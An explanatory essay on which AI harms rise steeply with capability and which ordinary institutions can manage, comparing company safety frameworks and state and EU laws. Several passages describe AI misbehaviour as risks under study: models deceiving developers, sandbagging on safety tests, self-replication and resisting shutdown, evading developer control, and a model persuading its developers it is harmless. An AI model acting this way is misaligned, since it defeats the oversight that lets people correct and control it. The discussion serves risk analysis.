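# Sudden and gradual AI risks: which harms grow with capability and which ordinary institutions can manage

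## What makes a harm sudden, gradual or manageable

People who study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort them into two groups. A gradual risk rises as AI systems improve and spread, with smaller harms visible along the way. A step-function risk stays low until systems pass some level of capability and then rises steeply. The name comes from a mathematical function whose graph runs flat, jumps, and runs flat again. The distinction matters because societies know a good deal about handling products that hurt people a few at a time, through courts, regulators and insurers, but much less about handling products that do almost no damage until they can do a great deal of it.

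The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT sometimes make up court decisions. A lawyer who relies on one gets caught when the other side looks it up. The judge fines the lawyer, colleagues hear about it, and software companies start selling citation checkers. If a model coaches an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, poor coaching produces failed experiments that nobody hears about, and the first success could cause an epidemic.

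*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with more than 100 contributing experts, covers both fabricated information and biological weapons. For fabricated information, it cites recorded failures and techniques that lower the failure rate, though not yet to the level that many high-stakes uses require. For biological weapons, it describes precautions against a possible harm. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

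### Four questions in one label

"Step function or gradual?" sounds like one question, but it contains at least four.

One factor is whether harm grows steadily with capability or changes little until capability reaches some point and then rises sharply. Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, ranked harms by the capability each needs. He thought mass phishing needed models hardly better than those of early 2025, mass surveillance slightly better ones, and mass unemployment much better ones. Weapons that one person could build with AI's help would need still more capable models. On this view, each harm has its own capability threshold, and catastrophic harms have higher ones. The capability can also be narrow. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article on the news site Transformer, argues that a model could be superhuman at biology, mediocre at everything else,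 and still help cause a disaster.

Harms also differ in whether they arrive as one event or as many, and in whether people have dealt with something similar before and so have laws, habits and professions that fit. Lawyers misquoted cases long before chatbots, and bar associations punished them for it. There is much less precedent for software that works around its operators' instructions.

The last factor is whether society can learn from early cases and correct the problem. People have to notice the early cases and survive them, and the system causing the harm has to be one that someone can still fix. A company can patch its chatbot overnight, but if it releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, it can't patch the copies other people hold.

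These questions are separate, so a harm that appears suddenly may still be manageable. A new kind of phishing could spread within weeks of a model's release and still reach banks as thousands of small frauds, which banks know how to handle. Air crashes are sudden and deadly, but aviation authorities have learned from them for decades. A slow harm can be unmanageable, as in accumulative risk, where many smaller harms together weaken society until they produce a catastrophe. OpenAI's five criteria for choosing which severe risks to track combine several of these questions.

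"Ordinary means" here covers the tools societies already use on other technologies: liability, regulation, product fixes, policing, professional discipline and insurance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by California's governor, cites seat belts, building codes and pesticide rules as cases where such tools worked without stifling the industry. Some regulators set numerical limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Long operating records and component tests help engineers estimate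 such figures, but nothing comparable exists yet for AI.

Governments have to decide how much of a harm to attribute to AI. Bommasani and colleagues recommend looking at marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines. A model that repeats what a library book contains adds little, while one that tells a novice why an experiment failed may add a lot. The weakness of this measure is that the baseline shifts as new models are released. Once last year's open-weight models count as existing tools, this year's model seems to add almost no risk, and many small additions can add up to a large increase in risk without any single release standing out.

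### How smooth progress produces a steep rise

A harm can rise steeply even when the technology behind it improves smoothly. Suppose a dangerous task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each step has the same independent chance of success. The chance of completing the task is then the chance of completing one step, raised to the 20th power.

| Success at each step | Whole task, no second chances | Whole task, one retry per step |
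| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.1% | 15% |
| 80% | 1% | 44% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |

In the middle column, improving a model's reliability from 80% to 81% per step raises its success rate on the whole task by about a third of a percentage point, which no ordinary test would detect. The same one-point improvement per step, from 98% to 99%, raises it by 15 points.

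Real AI systems behave at least roughly like this. The evaluation organisation METR timed people on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need for the task explained METR's results about as well as METR's more complicated curve. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task.

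Retries are one of two things the independence assumption leaves out. If an agent notices a failed step and gets one fresh attempt, a step with a 90% success rate rises to 99%, and the success rate for the whole task rises from 12% to 82%. The right-hand column of the table shows that retries shift the steep part of the curve to weaker models without flattening it. METR's researchers saw some of this when they read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They found newer models much better at adapting to mistakes, while older ones had tended to repeat the action that failed.

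Errors can also come in clusters. In the extreme case, an agent either understands a task or does not, so all 20 steps succeed or fail together. A 90% success rate per step then gives a 90% success rate for the whole task, and small gains in per-step reliability no longer cause a sudden jump in whole-task success.

Measurements differ on how far agents depart from the simple formula. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models over 23,392 attempts and concluded that reliability falls faster than independence predicts. Its example, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 76% of short tasks and 22% of tasks four times as long, where the formula gives 33%. But the average over all ten models fell only from 76% to about 50%, where the formula gives 34%, so most of the models can't have followed that example. For another model, the share of runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short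 tasks to 25% on the longest, which suggests that the long tasks were also harder from the start.

In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that curves of success against task length cannot settle this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce exactly the same curve as a declining failure rate. Repeated attempts at the same task are better evidence. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, whereas about 60% would be expected if attempts were independent. Some of that agreement may come from shared computing set-ups. Taken at face value, it means that a model that fails at a particular task will probably fail again, and one that succeeds can probably succeed again. Success averaged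 over many tasks then changes smoothly, while success on any single task changes more abruptly, and the single task is what matters to someone worried about one specific weapon.

### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

From 2022 onwards, researchers argued over much the same arithmetic in test scores. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but small ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extending the trend from small models. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when their scores jumped. Scores for Google's LaMDA jumped at 68 billion. The paper cautioned that all-or-nothing marking can make many small gains look like one sudden gain.

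Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), developed that caution into a full explanation. They assumed that a model's accuracy on each token, or chunk of text, improves smoothly with size. If a five-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, the score is the per-token accuracy raised to the fifth power, which can look like a sudden jump as models grow. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit on the same arithmetic answers, the improvement looked gradual. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. The calculation treats errors on different tokens as independent, which they concede in a footnote "is not true", but they add that the approximation matches the observed pattern.

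Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, objected that partial credit can mislead too, since a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also collected later experiments in which performance still jumped under smoother measures. In one, a separate team (also led by a researcher named Zhao) trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, identical except for their random starting points. Near the critical size, the models split into a group that had learned the task and a group that had not, although the odds of landing in the successful group rose smoothly with size. By contrast, an analysis of several thousand public models found no sharp transition on any of twelve standard tests.

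Evaluators have less choice in how they measure harm than in how they score exams. A virus that fails to infect, or a break-in that stops at the last password, doesn't count as a partial success. When a dangerous task needs every step to work, all-or-nothing scoring is accurate, and the jump it shows is real. The work of Schaeffer and colleagues does offer a chance of warning. If performance on single steps improves smoothly, an evaluator who tests each step separately can see the steep rise coming while the whole task still fails nearly every time.

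In *Continuity Assumptions*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit distinguished a true step from a very steep slope. The two look identical from far away, but only the slope has a middle, where systems are somewhat dangerous but not yet good at causing harm. For instance, models might try to deceive their developers and do it badly. People can study such systems and fix their mistakes, or stop, whereas a true step gives them only one attempt. Kulveit thought differing hunches on this point explained much of the disagreement about AI safety, though he did not claim that slopes are safe.

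Commenters objected that if a system went from a small child's level to far beyond any human in 24 hours, its progress would be continuous, but that would help nobody. Kulveit replied that developers with decent oversight could still halt partway. Another reader asked how they would know when to halt if the system had reason to appear weaker than it was. In this exchange, whether the change is mathematically continuous matters less than whether it happens faster than people can respond.

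Ord's model gives a rough estimate of that pace. In early 2025 METR found that the length of task agents could complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, agents' success on a task of fixed length would go from 1% to 50% in about 19 months and reach 80% a year later. That is plenty of time for a company to change a product, but barely enough for a legislature that starts drafting only after the first clear incident.

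### Two risks with the same expected cost

Suppose that in a given year AI tools cause 10,000 separate losses of $1 million each, and that there is also a 1% chance of a single $1 trillion loss. Both have an expected cost of $10 billion, so a planner who looks only at expected cost has no reason to prefer one to the other.

An insurer can price the 10,000 losses far more easily than the trillion-dollar loss, because they leave 10,000 claims to sort by cause and customer. They also give courts enough disputes to work out who counts as careless, and engineers enough failures to find recurring faults. The trillion-dollar loss leaves no record in most years. If its yearly chance is 1%, a decade passes without it about 90% of the time, compared with 99% if the chance is 0.1%. Ten quiet years therefore do little to tell these two chances apart, although the average yearly loss is ten times larger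 at 1%. Saving up for the loss would also take too long, since a fund that collected $10 billion a year would need a century to reach $1 trillion. Statisticians call this a tail risk, meaning a rare outcome so large that it dominates expected losses.

The comparison makes frequent losses look too manageable, because it assumes that somebody notices each one and has a reason to complain. Carlini expected companies to guard against single failures that cost billions. He worried more about a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people, who would each lose a few dollars, too little for anyone to sue over. Ten thousand losses can also share one cause. If every affected firm runs the same faulty model, the insurer has in effect covered one event, and its averages are much less reliable.

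Decisions about tail risks therefore cannot rest on a record of past losses. Koessler and colleagues want AI companies to state how much risk they accept, as aviation does, but they consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. Testing whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work is far easier than estimating the odds of an attack.

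### How official reports divide the risks

The best-known official version of the distinction sorts harms by the strength of the evidence for them. Bommasani and colleagues took it from the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, and summarised it as two lists. The first covers harms with clear and established evidence: scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations. The second covers harms with "unclear but growing evidence", tied to increasing capabilities: large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system). Experts disagreed widely about the second list, with some thinking the harms were decades away and others thinking they could come within months.

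A year later, for the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left bias, privacy and copyright to other bodies. They now listed cybersecurity alongside AI-generated media as an area with robust evidence, and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. By September the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, was more concerned. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, Bengio told the UN that a misaligned goal (one its developers did not intend), the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together that summer in a real system.

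So the official split reflects what researchers could show on a certain date, not how each harm responds to capability. Hacking moved from one list to the other within about a year, and it may still rise steeply from its current level. A government that reads "unclear evidence" as "small risk" will tend to act late. Bengio and colleagues describe the underlying problem as an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may lock in useless rules but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. In July 2026, the UN panel warned that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). However, evidence can be available before anyone is harmed. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

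An older pair of labels, "near-term" and "long-term", causes similar trouble. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers used the two terms for four different things: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are, and how severe. Mixing these meanings led researchers to neglect problems that fit both labels. For example, simple algorithms already in use might entrench inequality for generations, which makes them near-term by capability and long-term by effect. The confusion also led opponents to argue about different claims. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on when it would arrive.

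Iluobe and Selvan (2026) cite this warning in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* but still follow the habit. They divide AI safety into "proximate" risks, which are near-term and relatively tractable, and "structural" risks, which may grow with capability and which no country can handle through domestic regulation alone. They class cybercrime as proximate, whereas the California summary listed AI-enabled hacking with biological attacks and loss of control.

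## How companies and laws decide which risks count as catastrophic

Release decisions at companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, depend on whether hacking is classed with everyday crime or with biological weapons. Several companies have published lists of the dangers they test for and the results that would make them hold a model back, and governments have since written their own definitions. Each list separates a few harms that need special precautions from a much larger number left to ordinary means, but the lists differ on which harms need those precautions.

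OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), used the same dollar threshold but referred only to harm to "many individuals", without giving a number. OpenAI handles smaller harms under other policies. It says it set the threshold high so that the worst outcomes get attention in proportion to their size.

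### Five criteria for a severe risk

OpenAI puts a capability on its main list, the "tracked categories", only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from the AI capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible scenario reaches the bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
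4. Net new: without frontier AI, and with tools like those of 2021, the same kind of attacker could not have brought about the same outcome at that scale or cost.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no workable remedy can prevent it once the process has begun.

OpenAI concluded that three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI research.

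An untrained person making a dangerous virus with a model's help meets all five criteria. The causal chain is easy to describe. The model explains why each experiment failed, until the person succeeds in making the pathogen. OpenAI can test parts of this, and its evaluations follow five stages from the first idea to the release of the agent, including troubleshooting laboratory work. An epidemic could kill thousands, and nobody can recall an infectious virus after its release. Experts already know how to make the pathogen, but the risk still meets the fourth criterion because a new kind of person can now make it.

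Invented court citations do not count as a catastrophic risk under these criteria. They are certainly plausible, since judges keep finding them, and a tester can measure how often they occur by looking up every case that a model cites. But no realistic number of bad briefs would kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The fifth criterion also rules them out, because a judge can reject the brief and an appeals court can reverse a decision that relied on it.

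Slow harms are harder to classify. A harm can meet the fifth criterion by being either sudden or irreversible, so some accumulative risks might meet it even if they take decades to develop. They would probably fail the second criterion, though, because no test that a company runs on a model before release can measure the gradual weakening of a society.

The fourth criterion is partly about precedent, and the fifth covers both whether the harm arrives all at once and whether anyone can correct it. None of the five concerns how steeply a risk rises with capability. OpenAI's framework does rely on a judgment about this, but that judgment is built into the thresholds.

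The baseline for marginal risk shifts as new models come out, which weakens marginal risk as a measure. The fourth criterion avoids this problem by fixing the baseline at the tools available in 2021.

### High, Critical and the levels below

Each risk category that OpenAI tracks has two capability thresholds. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described High capability as able to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as able to introduce unprecedented ones. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development, because an employee, an intruder or the model itself could cause harm before any customer has access.

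| Category | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process through connected equipment without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
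| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth for several months |

In biology, High capability gives more people access to known weapons. Critical capability could produce a pathogen with no vaccine, and OpenAI estimates millions of deaths in that case.

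OpenAI sets two thresholds and requires no safeguards below the first, called High. This makes sense for a risk that jumps suddenly, if models below High add almost no danger. It works less well for a risk that grows steadily, because a model just below the threshold is nearly as dangerous as one just above it but triggers no safeguards. OpenAI slightly reduces this problem by promising to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross the threshold.

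The 2023 framework also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI dropped because they played no part in its work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he was sorry to lose them because they had let outsiders track each model as it approached the dangerous end of the scale. He had once scored one of OpenAI's models himself, giving it 2.1 out of 4 for cybersecurity and 1.5 for persuasion.

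Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has since moved the other way. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a system based on "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. On 17 April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. These earlier levels are a hedge against misjudging how risk grows with capability. If the risk turns out to rise gradually, the company will already have been monitoring models at the stage where the smaller harms appear.

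A company's models can also move quickly from one threshold to the next. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated another model Critical. Mowshowitz had worried in 2025 about how fast that step might come.

Mowshowitz had a sharper complaint about self-improvement. The second half of the Critical definition requires a fivefold speed-up in model development that lasts several months, and OpenAI's example is a new generation of models every four weeks. Mowshowitz calculated that by the time OpenAI could confirm such a speed-up, it would be at least three generations further on, and probably four, because each new model would speed up work on the next. OpenAI calls this half a lagging indicator and relies on the other half, a superhuman research agent, for earlier warning. Mowshowitz thought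 that threshold was far too high as well. In the 2023 version, a model was Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, copy itself out of the company's systems, or survive and replicate on its own.

OpenAI also had no finished plan for models that reached Critical, as another critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. For all three categories, the 2025 framework promised to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August 2026 that it was still rewriting the document, when its Astra model was close to the Critical threshold.

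### How persuasion left the list and came back

In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and models' ability to act on their own. It defined each level by the human persuasion a model could replace. A Low model was about as convincing as a low-quality article. A Medium model matched an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a random person. A High model matched a "country-wide change agent" who could dramatically affect an election, and a Critical model could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI worried that strong persuasion, which normally takes a lot of human effort, would become much easier because a model can produce content up to its own level at almost no cost. Under this framework, OpenAI could not release a model that was still High after safeguards, or continue developing one that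 was still Critical.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework entirely, rather than moving it to the new "research categories", a second list for risks that need more study. OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit the framework's criteria and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It mentioned its support for technical standards and state laws on tracing where digital content comes from. It would instead rely on its published rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of covert influence operations.

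OpenAI pointed to its definition of severe harm but didn't explain which criterion persuasion failed. That is odd, because its 2023 framework had described a model rated Critical for persuasion as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. Mowshowitz found only one criterion, the fifth, that might exclude persuasion. He traced it to Meta, the owner of Facebook, and OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for its criteria.

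He accepted some of the reasoning. If people can deal with a harm after it starts, a company has less need to prevent it in advance. But persuasion can interfere with the repair, because people whom a model has convinced won't want to undo the result. A sufficiently persuasive model could also convince its own developers that it wasn't persuasive.

This objection is much stronger at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Someone who reads a misleading opinion piece still hears from opponents, journalists and friends the next day, and may change their mind again. Those corrections would do little to counter a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Experiments on AI persuasion have measured far smaller effects than that. OpenAI could have kept the top two levels and left the rest to its usage rules.

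In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported a mix of other reactions for Fortune magazine. Oren Etzioni, the computer scientist who had disputed Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI, called the decision a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said it ignored context, since persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. A safety researcher who asked not to be named defended OpenAI, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and vaguer than helping someone carry out a chemical attack. That is a better argument than the one OpenAI made, because a tester can check whether a model's exploit breaks into a computer but can't directly test whether the model could sway a national election as a "country-wide change agent".

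Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind made the opposite decision and added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. Flynn and colleagues define this capability as the power to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. The definition refers to change "over the course of interactions with the model", so the harm can be gradual, but it must reach a severe scale.

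OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. With this last category, OpenAI again lists persuasion, under another name. The first three risks have three tiers of capability each, but manipulation has none. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests before it.

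When OpenAI published the new document, it described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). So in the summer of 2026, OpenAI included manipulation in the list it kept for regulators but not in the one it kept for itself. OpenAI cited no new evidence about how persuasive its models were, either when it dropped the category or when it restored it.

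### Limits that depend on competitors

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The case for this clause rests on marginal risk, because OpenAI prevents much less harm by withholding a dangerous capability once it is freely available elsewhere. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Mowshowitz was more sympathetic, because a public announcement would expose the reckless company. But he saw that two companies could each claim that the other was the reckless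 one, and he wanted OpenAI to name the rival. The clause brings back the moving baseline that the 2021 comparison was supposed to exclude. The tools of 2021 still determine whether a model counts as High, but competitors now affect how much protection a High model gets.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone through a similar change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, a few months before OpenAI's first framework, tied safeguards to "AI Safety Levels" modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its threshold for biological and similar weapons, which resembled OpenAI's High level, was significant help for people with a basic technical background. Anthropic originally promised to stop training more capable models if it could not implement the matching safeguards. It gave up that unconditional promise in version 3, of February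 2026, arguing that pausing careful developers while others carried on could make the world less safe. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and gives a larger role to published risk reports.

A company can change the limits it sets for itself for reasons unrelated to the hazard. Its leaders can also overrule its safety staff. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations, but the leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

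### What the laws count

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, sets a much lower threshold than OpenAI does. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by evading the control of its developer or user; or by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

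OpenAI's governance framework repeats this threshold but mentions only deaths, not the serious injuries that the statute also counts. An attack that sickens thousands and kills 20 could therefore meet the statute's casualty threshold but not the framework's.

The statute also contains a marginal-risk test. It excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier ones. Information available only from other chatbots therefore doesn't count as already available, so California's baseline doesn't drift as chatbots give out more. OpenAI's 2021 baseline date has much the same effect.

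SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents to the state. It does not ban models that pose such risks, and developers choose their own capability thresholds. The law's bar of 50 people therefore determines which risks a company has to explain to the public, whereas OpenAI's bar of thousands helps determine which models the company holds back. This difference explains some of the gap between the two bars, since a state can reasonably demand an explanation for risks that would not justify stopping a release.

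New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, setting the threshold for catastrophic harm at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026.

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk without a casualty figure. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the European market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which names four risks they must always assess. The same four appear in OpenAI's governance framework.

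| Definition | People | Money | Single incident? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not required |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Required |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Not required |
| European Union, AI Act | No figure | No figure | Not required |

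If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times California's for the number of people harmed and 200 times for financial damage. A disaster on the scale of a full airliner crash would be well above California's threshold but far below OpenAI's.

The two American states define catastrophic risk by casualties and monetary damage. A manipulated election may cause neither, in which case it isn't a catastrophic risk in California, however large its other effects. The European definition can cover it because it includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. This is very probably why OpenAI put manipulation back on a list in 2026, since its governance framework mainly addresses two laws and only the European one gives it a reason to. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported complaints from members of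 the European Parliament that a draft of the code had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final version made harmful manipulation one of the four required risks.

### What "a single incident" leaves out

California's wording can exclude gradual harms even when they add up to a large loss. In the earlier example, 10,000 separate losses of $1 million each total $10 billion, ten times the statutory threshold. But if each loss is its own incident, each falls far below the threshold, and the law doesn't count their total. The trillion-dollar loss with the same expected cost is a thousand times the threshold, so it would qualify if the model caused it in one of the listed ways.

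Deaths can also be spread out. Several liability suits against AI companies concern people who harmed themselves after long conversations with a chatbot. Such cases happen one at a time and in different places, so even more than 50 deaths would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, which requires a "single incident". Mass unemployment would fall outside the definition even without that requirement, because a lost job is not damage to property.

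The restriction makes sense because, without it, almost any flaw in a popular product might count as catastrophic. Hundreds of millions of people use the most popular chatbots, and if 200 million of them each lost $5 to bad advice, the total would reach $1 billion. The special rules would then take over cases that belong under ordinary consumer law. The restriction limits the new duties to cases in which ordinary measures would come too late.

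But the argument works only if ordinary tools catch the distributed harms, and small losses often go unreported. The word "incident" is also ambiguous. Suppose one flaw leads thousands of copies of the same model to empty customers' bank accounts over a weekend. An engineer would probably call that one failure, but the customers' lawyers might file thousands of claims. A court would find a catastrophe only if it treated the losses as a single incident.

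OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no such wording, so in theory many small harms could qualify by adding up to hundreds of billions of dollars. The fifth criterion excludes most of them, because people can usually remedy small harms as they appear. But a distributed harm that nobody could stop would still meet OpenAI's definition, though not California's.

### Does "measurable" favour what is easy to measure?

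One objection to OpenAI's second criterion is that companies will prepare for the dangers they can test rather than the worst ones. Two of the research categories offer some support for this. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a safety test. Sandbagging is inherently difficult to measure, and a model that did it well would make the measurements in every other category unreliable. The other is autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and pay for its own computing. OpenAI tracked it in 2023 but later moved it to the research categories because its account of how the harm would come about was not "sufficiently mature". Mowshowitz replied that the need for more research doesn't make a risk go away.

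OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the research list partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information, which makes the risk hard to measure but doesn't reduce it. OpenAI also noted that building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which no chatbot can supply.

OpenAI's 2023 framework included a process for finding "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks that nobody had yet identified. The 2025 version drops this process and provides for revisions when OpenAI learns something new. Mowshowitz thought this missed the purpose, which was to treat surprises as a danger before anyone could name them. A company can't write a test for a danger it hasn't thought of, so a strict requirement that risks be measurable will always exclude unknown ones.

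The counterargument is that a threshold must be measurable. If a rule requires OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards when a model becomes "too persuasive", engineers can't test whether the model has reached that point, and outsiders can't hold the company to the rule. A company under commercial pressure will tend to read a vague rule as permitting release. Koessler and colleagues preferred capability thresholds to risk estimates for a related reason.

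Lawmakers made a similar choice when they decided which models to cover. The European Union presumes that a model is in the most capable class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and California sets its threshold at 10^26. Developers can count calculations without testing a model for danger, but the count is a poor guide to what the model can do because engineers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

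The tests behind OpenAI's thresholds are less exact than the reply suggests. OpenAI treats each set of results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Some of its tests can show that a model has not reached a threshold but can't show that it has. The Safety Advisory Group then makes what the framework calls a holistic judgment. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" Critical capability in Astra. It tightened security and paused some internal work on the model more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

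For risks that OpenAI can't measure, Mowshowitz wanted the company to make a qualitative assessment and treat a suspected High capability as High. OpenAI already acts on suspicion in the categories it tracks, so its reason for requiring good measurements elsewhere is weaker than it first appears. It still needs a test that a harmless model would pass, because otherwise the rule would apply to every model forever and the company would end up ignoring it. Sandbagging probably meets this lower standard, since testers can train a model to try its hardest and see whether its scores jump. For persuasion on the scale of an election, there is no agreed test that would clear a model.

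OpenAI's plan to watch for manipulation after release is reasonable if manipulation grows gradually, because investigators can find the early campaigns and the company can close the accounts behind them. For a pathogen, the first evidence from monitoring might be an outbreak. Testing before release therefore matters most for sudden risks, while measurement after release may be enough for gradual ones. OpenAI's second criterion requires capability tests for both kinds.

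## False answers and biased decisions

Monitoring after release only helps if somebody notices the harm and can make the people responsible stop. For several years, courts have dealt with two of the most familiar complaints about AI, that it makes things up and that it discriminates. Judges took only months to punish the lawyers in the first well-known case of filing court decisions invented by AI, but a lawsuit over hiring software has run for nearly four years without a ruling on whether the software discriminates.

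### Why chatbots invent court cases

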